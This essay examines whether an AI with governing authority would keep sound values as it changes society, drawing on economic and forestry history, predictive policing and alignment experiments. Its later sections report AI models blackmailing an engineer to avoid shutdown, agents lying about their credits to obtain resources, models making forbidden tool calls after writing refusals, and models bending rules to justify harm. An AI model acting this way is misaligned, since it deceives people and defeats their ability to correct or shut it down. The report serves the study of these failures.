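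More feedback from the designers would fix the confusion about share prices, because they already know what they want. It would help less with the teddies, because the designers would be forming their opinion as they gave it. Armstrong admits that the result might depend on which analogy came to mind first or how they heard the story.

He thinks people usually manage this without disaster and rarely decide, for instance, that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. He also argues that a very capable AI couldn't avoid such questions by sticking to ordinary plans, because ordinary plans have odd side effects. The cheapest way to set up a company might involve hiring someone who would spend the salary on making teddies at home. An AI that foresaw this would have to decide whether avoiding it was worth the extra cost.

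In the story, a government outside the company acts as a safeguard by banning the teddies. If the AI were the government, it would have to decide on the ban with the same values that had led to the teddies' approval.

### Can an AI extend its concepts?

Franklin and colleagues propose concept extrapolation as the remedy, which means extending a concept to a new environment while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. People do this all the time, and much of the legal work of parliaments is clarifying old terms for new situations. Armstrong's favourite moral example is the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. The people who wrote the statement didn't intend this, but he sees a fairly straight line between the two.

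Some concepts have one clear successor. Energy means something slightly different after relativity, but physicists had little doubt about how to carry the concept over. Temperature has at least two successors, the physicist's quantity and the feeling of being hot or cold. "Contribution" in the automated town, like temperature, seems to have more than one successor.

An AI could still help a great deal by noticing that a concept now has more than one possible meaning. Armstrong and his colleagues built a test with pictures of smiling faces that carry the word "happy" and unsmiling faces that carry the word "sad". The AI then sees pictures in which the face and the word don't match, and it should produce several possible interpretations of its reward. In the town, such an AI would report that "contribution" could now mean either output or effort, and a town council could decide which meaning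 to use.

If nobody is available to choose, Armstrong suggests a cautious mixture of the candidates. One version adds the logarithms of a plan's scores under each reading, so a score near zero under any reading makes the plan do very badly overall. A simpler mixture is enough for the town. If the administration split the contribution half equally between output and effort, Ana would get 42.5 credits, Ben 52.5, Carla 75 and Dov 30. This would ruin nobody, though few people would think it ideal.

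Money is easy to divide, but Daniel Filan, who interviewed Armstrong for AXRP, objected that two extensions of a value might be exact opposites in the new conditions, which would leave no way to mix them. Armstrong replied that an AI can ignore a sudden reversal if nothing in people's behaviour hints at it. He agreed that strictly opposed values can't be mixed, and he called his mixture a placeholder for a fuller method. In the teddies example, making half as many would not be a compromise with somebody who thinks it wrong to make any.

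The history of equality also offers only limited reassurance about a governing AI. Getting from the original statement of equality to votes for women took well over a century, and the people left out did much of the arguing. An AI that extended "equality" or "contribution" for a whole society in an afternoon might reach a good answer, but it would have skipped the process that produced Armstrong's best example. Armstrong says that such extensions can also fail, and that people need much more experience of when they do.

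*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) gives a similar reply from law. It draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who argued that the practices that serve a value can change while the value stays the same. The old and new practices may look contradictory to an outsider. Paying Ana to drive a bus and later paying her to visit neighbours could both be ways of rewarding contribution. The paper proposes that developers give an AI human decisions on a wide range of cases as well as written principles. This would help most if people in the changed town kept making new decisions, because decisions from the old town would have the same gap as the original tests.

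### Would an AI extend them as people would?

Carlsmith thinks that a large part of what philosophers do is extend concepts to unfamiliar cases. Philosophers compare a general principle with their intuitions about particular cases and revise both until they fit together reasonably well. An AI that has to handle unfamiliar situations therefore needs to be both able and disposed to do the kind of philosophy that people would endorse on reflection.

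He expects any sufficiently advanced AI to develop the capability eventually, and he regards disposition as the main challenge. This improves the prospects for unchanged values, because an AI that values extending its concepts as people would endorse doesn't have to apply a fixed meaning of "contribution" in the automated town. But that value also has to survive the change. Developers would have tested it on questions from the old society, and the meaning of "what people would endorse on reflection" could itself split. A reader commenting below the essay worries that AIs might overtake people in most fields while still being poor at philosophy, and that by then it could be too late to stop.

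Carlsmith also argues that an AI's concepts don't have to match human ones exactly. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be honest whenever it matters, and an AI with a slightly inhuman idea of honesty might be too. How much difference is tolerable depends on which situations the AI meets. A governing AI helps create those situations, unlike an AI that follows instructions in an office.

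Carlsmith thinks that in many cases there may be no single correct way to extend a concept. For example, he doubts that existing moral practice settles whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. People may still care that an AI extends their concepts the way they would, even if that way is complicated and they couldn't describe it. This is manageable for personal assistants, since different people can have assistants that extend "honest" or "fair" differently. But the town has one pot of money, so a governing AI would have to pick one reading of "contribution" for everybody or give up some of its authority by leaving the choice to districts or a vote.

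Carlsmith points out that the stakes often fall as a case gets stranger. Someone who values life might wonder whether a self-replicating pattern in a computer simulation is alive. The features that make the pattern a doubtful case also make it matter less, so a wrong answer does little harm. This is plausible for computer patterns, but much less so for a transplant patient, who had as much to lose as anyone despite being an odd case for the old definition of death. And under a governing AI, a case that was marginal in the old society can become the normal one. In the automated town, Ana and Ben are half the adult population, and both are doubtful cases of "contributor".

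Carlsmith also argues that societies constantly get philosophical questions wrong and survive. For example, people disagree about whether a fetus is a person, so many of them must be mistaken. He thinks such errors can do great harm, but are existential only if they fix society's direction for the long term. A bad income rule does limited damage if Ana and Ben can vote, complain and get it changed within a year or two.

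Wide authority makes that kind of correction less certain. Carlsmith says mistakes in policy decisions, such as early ones about space colonisation and global governance, could be catastrophic if wrong answers get locked in or go uncorrected for too long. He says an AI that is unsure can often just ask people, but not when the matter is too complicated for them to understand, when there is no time, or when the way the AI puts the question would determine the answer. The last case is part of his main worry, manipulation, which a later section covers.

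He also opposes building a sovereign AI, meaning one that people trust to pursue its values without accepting human correction. He wants AIs that follow instructions and strengthen the human institutions that deal with such questions. His reassurances are therefore mostly about systems with less authority than a governing AI. They would still apply to an AI administration as long as people could overrule it and kept doing so when they disliked the results. After twenty years of the output reading, though, Carla's family would own most of the town, and people might find a proposal to count Ana's visits as work as strange as they would have found Carla's 120 credits at the start.

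## What happened when policies and models changed what they were fitted to?

Long before anyone proposed letting an AI govern, officials were acting on rules fitted to their societies and changing those societies in the process. When such a rule fails, the failure is one of prediction if the officials would have decided differently with a correct forecast, and one of values if they would have gone ahead anyway. The best-known cases are well known because they went badly, so they show how such failures happen but not how often.

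### The Phillips curve

In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips found that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had generally risen faster when unemployment was low. Two years later Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a similar curve for American prices in *Analytical Aspects of Anti-Inflation Policy*. They guessed that stable prices would require unemployment of 5 to 6%, and that 3% unemployment would mean inflation of 4 to 5% a year. They described the curve as a menu from which a government could choose, but warned that it might move.

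For most of the 1960s the United States stayed close to such a curve. Unemployment fell from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969, while inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. But in 1975 unemployment was 8.5% and inflation was about 9%, whereas the old curve implied almost no inflation at that level of unemployment.

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps had explained in the late 1960s why this might happen. The old records came mostly from years in which people expected prices to stay roughly level. If a government then spends more, prices rise, but firms are still paying the wages they agreed earlier, so labour is cheaper for them and they hire more people. At the next pay round workers ask for enough to cover the higher prices, and the reason for the extra hiring disappears. The government can bring it back only by pushing inflation above what people now expect.

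A simple equation captures this:

π = πᵉ + b(u* − u).

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expect, u is unemployment, and u* is the unemployment rate at which inflation matches expectations. The number b measures how strongly inflation responds to unemployment. Suppose u* is 6%, b is 1, people expect last year's inflation to continue, and a government holds unemployment at 4% for three years.

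| Year | Expected inflation | Unemployment | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 4% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 4% | 4% | 6% |
| 4 | 6% | 6% | 6% |

An economist who saw only years 0 and 1 would conclude that the country could cut unemployment by two points if it accepted 2% inflation. By year 4, unemployment is back where it started and inflation is 6%.

Robert Lucas generalized the argument in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). The equations in forecasting models describe how people decide what to buy, build or charge. People base those decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the equations that economists used to choose it. Lucas applied this to consumption and investment as well as to the Phillips curve. If people understand a policy, they may adjust their expectations before they see its effects.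 A credible announcement that unemployment will stay at 4% could raise expected inflation at once, which would eliminate even the first year's gain.

The failure showed up in monthly statistics, and critics of the Phillips curve could already explain it. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply, and inflation fell from 13.5% in 1980 to 3.2% in 1983, though unemployment reached 10.8% during that period. The original failure was mainly one of prediction. Governments wanted jobs and stable prices throughout, and a correct forecast would have shown them that the extra jobs wouldn't last.

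But the 1970s are not a clean test of Lucas's argument, because oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which would have raised prices and unemployment whatever people expected of the government. Ericsson and Irons (1995) reviewed the papers that cited Lucas in *The Lucas Critique in Practice* and found little evidence that the problem he described had mattered in real models. Rudebusch (2005) argued in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* that past changes in American monetary policy would have altered the fitted equations too little to detect. Lubik and Surico (2010) disagreed in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*. They showed that the usual tests often miss such changes when the size of economic shocks also changes, and that the critique does matter in American data once the tests allow for this.

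*Modest Policy Interventions* (Leeper and Zha, 2003) may explain part of the disagreement. It argues that people don't revise their expectations much when a policy stays within its usual range. An old model can therefore be a decent guide to a quarter-point change in interest rates but a poor one to a new system of government. An AI with wide authority could make either kind of change.

### German scientific forestry

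In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony began to compile tables of how much timber a standard tree of a given size and age would yield, and used them to plan the state's income from wood. James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) describes how they then remade the forests to suit the tables. They cleared the undergrowth and planted trees of the same age and species, often Norway spruce, in straight rows. At first this made the tables more accurate, because real forests now looked like the ones the tables described.

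The first generation of spruce grew very well, partly because it drew on soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Later generations often did worse. Scott relies on the forester Richard Plochmann, who wrote that two or three generations of pure spruce commonly lowered a site's quality grade by one or two classes. Plochmann put the loss of production at 20 to 30% and blamed the breakdown of the nutrient cycle. Rows of identical trees were also easily damaged by storms and insects.

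Plochmann's figure is an estimate for sites that declined, not the average loss across German forestry. Julian Evans (1999), in *Sustainability of Forest Plantations*, attributes much of the well-documented decline in Saxony to planting spruce on unsuitable sites. Pretzsch and colleagues (2014), in *Forest Stand Growth Dynamics in Central Europe Have Accelerated Since 1870*, found that spruce stands were adding volume about 10% faster than in 1960. They suggest that warmth, longer growing seasons and extra nitrogen caused the increase. Those changes could be hiding damage to the soil, so the finding doesn't settle whether Plochmann was right about the cause of the decline.

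Foresters noticed the problem by measuring timber, as they had from the start. But spruce takes around 80 years to mature, and Plochmann thought the harm took about a century to become clear. By then most of the people who had chosen the policy were dead. Their successors experimented with mixed planting, put up nest boxes for birds, and raised ant colonies to replace what clearing had removed.

Better forecasts would probably have persuaded the early foresters to plant differently, so the loss of timber was a failure of prediction. The harm to peasants came from what the state valued. Peasants had used the old forests for grazing, firewood, fodder and medicine, and the tables left these uses out. They were worse off even while the first generation of spruce was thriving, and a perfect forecast of timber yields would not have helped them.

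### Predictive policing

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2018), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues study police departments that use crime records to decide where to patrol. Officers find crime where they patrol, and the department adds what they find to the records, so the next day's prediction may send them back to the same place even if it has no more crime than elsewhere.

The model is an urn containing red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each morning the department draws a ball at random, sends its patrol to the matching district, and puts the ball back. If the patrol finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

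Suppose the two districts have the same crime rate and the urn starts with one ball of each colour. In the long run, the share of patrols going to A settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. There is a one in five chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols through early luck alone.

Suppose instead that a patrol finds crime on 60% of days in A and 50% of days in B. If *p* is A's share of the balls, the urn gains on average 0.6*p* red balls and 0.5(1 − *p*) black balls a day. A's share of the new balls is always larger than *p*, so *p* keeps growing until almost every patrol goes to A. The records then contain almost no recent crime from B, although B has nearly as much crime as A.

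The proposed correction discounts crimes found in places where the department was likely to look anyway. After a discovery in A, the department adds a ball only with probability 1 − *p*, and after a discovery in B only with probability *p*. New balls then arrive at rates of 0.6*p*(1 − *p*) and 0.5*p*(1 − *p*). The shared factor *p*(1 − *p*) cancels out, and patrols settle at a ratio of 6 to 5, or about 55% in A. Ensign and colleagues also consider crimes that residents report, which don't depend on where the patrol went. These reports weaken the feedback but don't remove it if the system still counts discoveries without a correction.

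There is less evidence from real police departments than from the model. In *To Predict and Serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial system, on drug crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although survey data suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. This was also a simulation, and PredPol said that its product did not use drug crimes or arrests. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler, 2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. The analysts may have shared the algorithm's biases, so the trial shows only that the algorithm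 did not make arrests noticeably more biased than the analysts did.

No one could have found the problem in the police records, because more patrols in A really would have found more crime there. To find it, Lum and Isaac needed a survey conducted independently of the police. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz banned predictive policing the same year.

A department that wants to match patrols to crime is making a predictive error here, which the correction fixes. But the original urn already suits a department that wants to find as many crimes as possible, because it sends everyone to A, where they will find the most. No correction to the data can settle which aim is right, or whether officers should be looking for drugs at all.

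### AI tax and economic planners

Economists responded to Lucas by building models from people's preferences and constraints, which they hoped would still hold when policy changed. AI researchers have tried to go further by simulating people who learn how to respond to policy. In *The AI Economist* (2020), Zheng, Trott and colleagues trained four simulated workers who gathered wood and stone, traded, and built houses. An AI planner set their tax rates at the start of each of ten periods, and both the planner and the workers learned by trial and error.

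The planner's score was equality multiplied by productivity. The planner scored 16% better than the next best system, which set taxes using the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula and estimates of how much people's earnings respond to taxes. It did well even though the workers learned to dodge tax by alternating between high and low earnings.

The researchers then tried a tax schedule from the simulation on American volunteers who played for real money. It did about as well as Saez's formula on equality and productivity, and significantly better on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. So the schedule carried over to people to some extent without retraining. But the researchers had to switch off trading because they couldn't make the controls usable, and they divided the income thresholds by three because people produced less. The players also blocked each other's access to resources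 and trapped each other in corners, which the simulated workers had not learned to do.

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in a later paper also called *The AI Economist*, say that their method "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because the simulated workers adapt to each policy. The workers can change how much they work and when, but their basic preferences, skills and available actions stay fixed, so no tax could lead them to start a new industry or teach their children to value leisure. The researchers say that nobody should apply their conclusions to a real economy. In *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design*, Trott, Srinivasa and colleagues (2021) fitted a related simulation to American pandemic data. Their policies held up when the researchers altered some of the fitted numbers, such as the infection rate, but they also warn that policies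 may not transfer well if the simulation is wrong.

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the workers with a hundred characters played by a small language model, with incomes based on census data. The planner, also a language model, raised the simulation's measure of welfare by 93% over the current American tax schedule. A schedule the researchers found by adjusting tax rates step by step raised it by 114%. They kept the workers' skills and the American tax brackets fixed, used the same language model throughout, and didn't test the planner in a different economy.

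In some runs the characters could vote to replace the planner, which Karten and colleagues say mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Voting lets people get rid of a bad policy, but it doesn't make the simulated workers respond more like real ones. It also caused problems, as in a run with three workers where two kept electing each other and left the third about 25% worse off.

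The most detailed attempt to match a real economy is probably *Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained simulated households on American spending and work records from 2014 to 2018, and then tested them on records from 2020 to 2024. The predicted and actual distributions of spending overlapped by 94.9%. The model did much worse on people without jobs. It predicted that only about 7% of the sample would work no hours, but the actual figure was 24.1%. It also did not predict the fall in output in 2020. An AI that used such a model to plan the automation of most work would be relying on its predictions about people without jobs, where it is weakest.

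When Mi and colleagues ran experiments with government borrowing, they held the households' learned rules fixed, along with the rest of the fitted model. Households could react to a change in their income, but they couldn't learn new ways of reacting, as Lucas worried people might. Mi and colleagues count among the obstacles to building such models that a new policy can alter people's behaviour and that institutions can evolve along with the people in them. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) points out that trained agents may generalise poorly to unfamiliar conditions, which are what policy experiments are about.

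Mi and colleagues also let a language model test tax policies in the simulation before choosing one. By 2025, simulated GDP was 8.89% higher than when the language model chose without the simulation, and 10.29% higher in a version with an epidemic. These gains exist only inside the simulation, which seems to have been used both to choose the policies and to score them.

In the same simulated economy, the planner's tax policy also depended on the goal the researchers gave it. When they told it to maximise GDP, it mostly chose lower and less progressive income taxes. When they told it to maximise social welfare, it raised taxes and made them more progressive, which increased measured welfare by 34.4% but reduced GDP by 11.11%. A better simulation would have made both plans more accurate, but it would not have shown which one to prefer.

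### Can a planner move to another economy?

Rawat (2026) concludes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that the successes of systems that learn by trial and error depend on accurate simulators. A planner that also worked in simulators it had not trained in would depend less on any one simulator being accurate. In the most encouraging result of this kind, *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (Hinterlang and Taenzer, 2024) trained an AI to set interest rates in a model of the American economy, then compared its rules with others in different economic models. The comparison suggested that the AI's rules were robust, which is some evidence that a planner can work outside the economy it learned from. But the job was narrow, and the same goal, steady inflation and output, made sense in all the models.

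*Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting* (Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal, 2026) describes a broader test, in which a language model would learn to make policy in some simulated economies and then govern others. The paper gives no results on whether what the model learns carries over to the new economies. In preliminary trials without a language model, whether raising interest rates during stagflation counted as an improvement could depend on how the score weighted inflation against output.

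Xu (2026) tested prediction instead of planning in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*. He trained several kinds of model on data from simulated economies, changed the government's policy rule, and had the models predict the next period. The table gives the errors of one of them, a transformer. In familiar conditions, errors in the basic economy were between about 0.004 and 0.08 on the same scale.

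| Simulated economy | Change of policy | Error after training on the old policy only | Error after training on many policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy | Higher, more persistent public spending | 2.913 | 0.297 |
| Economy with slow-moving prices | Stronger reaction to inflation | 0.194 | 0.140 |
| Economy with two types of household | Firmer control of debt and spending | 0.280 | 0.175 |
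| Two countries that trade | Interest rates also respond to the exchange rate | 0.179 | 0.180 |

Only the basic economy produced a collapse. Xu explains that the spending policy moved the economy outside the range the model had been fitted to, while the other three policies kept it within a smaller part of that range. He found large errors again, from about 3.3 to 18.9, when he made unemployment benefits more generous, introduced a carbon tax, or made it cheaper to start a firm. The danger therefore depends on the conditions a policy creates, and many ordinary reforms are meant to create new ones.

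Training on many policies reduced the error in the basic economy by about 90%. But Xu's simulator could generate correct data for any policy he chose, and the training data covered the range of policies he later tested. A government would need a reliable theory of its society to produce such data, especially for reforms that nobody has tried.

### What carries over to a governing AI

These cases strongly support the premise that authority changes the conditions a policy was based on, but they give less support to the premise that unchanged values go wrong as a result. With correct forecasts, American governments would have doubted the menu, foresters would have mixed their trees, and many police departments would have spread their patrols. The peasants' losses did come from the state's values, but those values were faulty from the start. Any peasant could have told the foresters so, and a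 careful check before the reform would have caught the fault. None of the cases resembles the automated town, where "contribution" came to have two meanings that nobody had needed to separate before.

The human institutions involved could often correct themselves, for reasons that might not hold under a governing AI. The Phillips curve had no authority of its own, so economists could argue against it and central bankers could stop using it. A governing AI would have a say in whether to accept the evidence against its own model. Correction also relied on figures that the policy hadn't shaped, such as the drug survey, and an administration that ran everything might leave few of them.

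An AI might well do better than people where results arrive quickly. It could have noticed the trouble with inflation within months and tried something else. But it would still have had to wait for the spruce to grow, and a reform of schools or family life may also take a generation to show its effects.

People could also recognise these failures because their standards had stayed much the same. High inflation looked as bad in 1980 as it would have in 1960. Großmann calls it "performative target shift" when an AI's actions change the values by which people judge it, and suggests that widespread contact with AI might gradually make people more willing to let it act on its own.

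## Do the values of current AI models hold up in unfamiliar conditions?

None of the historical cases clearly shows what happens to a sound value when society changes around it. Experiments on AI systems can test this more directly, because researchers can change a system's surroundings while leaving the system as it is.

The early experiments used simple games. Di Langosco and colleagues, who moved the coin in CoinRun, also trained an agent to open chests with keys. Keys were scarce in the training levels, so it made sense to pick up every one. In levels with many keys and few chests, the agent often kept collecting keys it had no use for. Both this and the CoinRun result are examples of goal misgeneralisation, for which Großmann cites their 2022 paper. The only change here was in how common keys and chests were. A governing AI could easily end a scarcity that had made one of its standards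 look sensible.

But that agent had learned only from its game. A language model's training text includes accounts of misers and of families who hoard food for years after a famine, so the model may well have learned the difference between wanting a means, such as keys, and wanting what it is for. Tests of language models from 2025 and 2026 are therefore better evidence.

### Five towns of AI agents

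*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a test of AI government. It ran five simulated towns for 15 days, with ten AI agents in each. Each town had more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The agents received real weather reports and news, and they died if they ran out of energy. Each had a lasting memory, a role such as engineer or conflict mediator, and more than 120 tools for actions such as sending messages, voting or punching someone.

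Any agent at the town hall could draft a proposal, which needed 70% approval to pass. Proposals could add a rule, share out resources, punish an agent or delete one. All five towns had the same roles, starting resources and rules, which banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding. Only the model behind the agents varied. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

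The table below counts successful punches, thefts and arson attacks as crimes. The crime totals for the single-model towns come from Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, and some of the proposal figures come from Gizmodo.

| Model behind the agents | Survivors | Crimes | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
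| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Between 55% and 85% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None after 4 days | 183 | 10 proposals, of which 80% passed |
| GPT-5-mini | None after 7 days | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes |
| All four | 3 of 10 | 237 | 59 proposals, of which 37% failed |

For the mixed town, Gizmodo gives 352 crimes, but the breakdown by agent that Akkil and colleagues published adds up to 237.

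The ten agents were the whole population and governed themselves by voting. Angelo's description of the simulations as "each governed by a different AI" is misleading, because no single AI ruled people or the other agents. The experiment shows how AI agents treat one another when they share a town, which is only indirect evidence of how an AI would treat people under its authority.

The Claude town was the most orderly, but its approval rate for proposals was 98%. Akkil and colleagues regard 55% to 85% as healthy and anything higher as rubber-stamping. Ten copies of one model will tend to approve each other's proposals, so a vote among them is a poor check on any flaw they share. The mixed town had much more dissent, though seven of its ten agents died.

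The Claude town had no recorded crimes, but it had the most confirmed deceptions. Akkil and colleagues used another AI model to flag possible lies, then checked the flagged statements against the town's records. In 18 cases, a Claude agent had told others that it had no credits left and would shut down unless they sent some, when the ledger showed that it still had credits. The Gemini town had five confirmed deceptions in total and the Grok town had four, although the Grok agents were active for only four days.

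Some models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. Crimes made up 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town but only 0.4% in the mixed town, while Claude agents went from no crimes to three in 8,168 actions. Akkil and colleagues call this pattern normative drift and argue that an agent's alignment depends partly on the norms of those around it. The change in the Grok agents is large enough to take seriously, but the change in the Claude agents is much weaker evidence because a single agent committed all three crimes. Agents running on the same model in the same town can also differ a great deal. Two of the three Gemini agents in the mixed town committed 216 of its 237 crimes, while the third committed only three.

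The towns didn't change much as societies. The Claude agents added 32 articles to their constitution, including a tax on inaction, but no town gained a new member, and the agents across all five towns created only two new tools in total. Theft and arson still meant the same thing on the last day, so the experiment tested whether agents would keep to familiar rules over two weeks, not whether those rules would still make sense in a different kind of society.

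Akkil and colleagues report one representative run for each town. They say repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different exact figures, and they warn against using the results to rank models. They also used cheaper models rather than each company's best, and the companies have since replaced all four with newer ones. The ranking of the towns is therefore out of date, but the experiment still gives a reason to test models for weeks and alongside other models. The towns had already diverged within the first week, and an hour-long test would probably have missed this.

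### Conflicts that written principles leave open

AI companies train their models partly on written principles, which they publish in documents called constitutions or model specifications. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for conflicts that these documents don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. AI models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in half an hour asks for a paragraph saying, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

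Twelve leading models answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues then examined five OpenAI models that share a published specification. They tested the models on 1,000 requests chosen at random and another 1,000 on which the models had disagreed strongly. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied with the specification.

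| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random requests | Requests with strong disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| All five complied | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one failed or was doubtful | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five failed or were doubtful | 1.1% | 5.1% |

When all five models fail in different ways, the specification may be at fault. Zhang and colleagues found principles in it that contradicted each other. Any two of the judges agreed only about 70% of the time, and they often disagreed because they interpreted the same principle differently.

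This resembles the automated town, where "contribution" had one meaning in practice until output and effort no longer went together. The models' makers had presumably approved their behaviour on ordinary requests, yet the models applied similar principles differently here. Claude models tended to favour ethical responsibility, Gemini favoured emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. Different answers can all be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues also made the requests difficult on purpose, so the figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use. But if one of these models governed a society, the choice of supplier could determine how that society resolved its open questions.

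It would help if developers could predict how training a model on one value affects its other values. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) tests whether these effects can be predicted from how similar the values are. The researchers took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, trained four open models on 49 of them, one value at a time, and measured the effect on all 66 in 11,188 scenarios where two values conflicted.

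The similarity between two values' written descriptions had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Comparing the models' internal activity while they applied the values gave a correlation of 0.45, and the highest possible for predictions of this type was about 0.89. Software measured the similarity of the descriptions, and a thoughtful person might have done better. Even so, two values with similar descriptions can behave very differently in training. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

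### From conversation to action

Most of these tests measure what a model says, but a governing AI would also act. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compares the same prompts with and without tools. Models that had fully refused a request in plain chat committed substantially more violations when they had tools to carry it out. In some cases a model wrote a refusal and made the forbidden tool call anyway. The request and the society stayed the same while the models' power to act increased, as it would on a much larger scale if an AI gained authority.

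Anthropic found a similar gap in its Claude 4 models. In a test set in a fictional company, some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Teaching Claude Why* that the main cause was safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. They tried several ways to fill that gap in the training and measured how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, on average, across three tests that tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

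| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of that material | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | About 1% |
| The same conversations, without a final rewrite to match Claude's constitution | 19% |

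The most encouraging result comes from the advice conversations. In these, a person had the problem and the AI only gave advice, while in the tests the AI itself faced a temptation and had tools to act on it. What the model learned from giving advice still carried over to its own actions, and this took about one twenty-eighth as much text as the examples that resembled the tests.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on situations much like the test improved its score but did not reduce bad behaviour in a separate, broader audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. A government that chose its AI by test score could therefore choose the one more likely to misbehave in unfamiliar conditions.

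OpenAI has evidence that good behaviour can carry over from one subject to another. For *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations in 12 fields that call for 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They used these for 5% of one model's training and gave a second model the same amount of training without them. The first model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model was significantly worse on three.

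In a stricter version, that 5% consisted only of health conversations. The model still improved on 17 tests that had nothing to do with health, including tests of deception and of cheating on programming tasks. This suggests that models learn more than narrow habits. If a model can learn honesty from questions about medicine and apply it to code, it might also apply it to an institution that doesn't exist yet. But people already know what honesty requires in medicine and programming, and they might not know what it requires in the new institution.

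### Examples and reasons

Teaching reasons as well as behaviour made a large difference in Anthropic's tests. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, show why with an experiment about cheese. They trained two copies of a small language model on different documents about how an AI should behave. One set explained that the AI prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and the other because they are American. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an AI preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example.

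When asked about other subjects, the first copy preferred cheaper art, transport and clothes, while the second gave more pro-American answers on politics and culture. The conversations about cheese fitted both values, and no number of similar conversations would have distinguished between the two. The experiment reproduced, in a real model, the problem that many rules fit the old cases. The explanations largely determined which rule the model learned.

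The method also worked on more serious behaviour. Li and colleagues trained two larger models on documents explaining why an AI should accept being replaced, then on examples of good conduct in conversation. They tested the models as email assistants that learned they might be replaced and had a chance to prevent it by doing harm. The rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Without the documents, training on examples that included written reasoning reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%. With far more of these examples, the second model did about as well without the documents, so reading the documents first may matter less when there is plenty of other training.

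Li and colleagues also compared explaining rules with adding more detailed ones. They wrote three versions of a document with the same five rules. One had only the rules, one added explanations, and one added sub-rules until it was as long as the version with explanations. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules.

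Explanations could help a governing AI in cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the people who approved "reward contribution" had never imagined automation, but had explained that they wanted everyone who does useful work to live well. An AI that understood this would probably pay Ana for visiting lonely neighbours after the buses no longer need drivers. If they had instead explained that they wanted people to make things that others will buy, the AI would probably favour Carla and her machines. But people would need to know their own reasons for approving a rule, and they often have several that have never conflicted.

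Not every attempt of this kind has worked. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model that, before reasoning training, was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well. It did better on questions similar to the documents. But in tests where it acted as an agent, its average score was about the same as the scores of a model trained on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving badly and a model trained on neither set.

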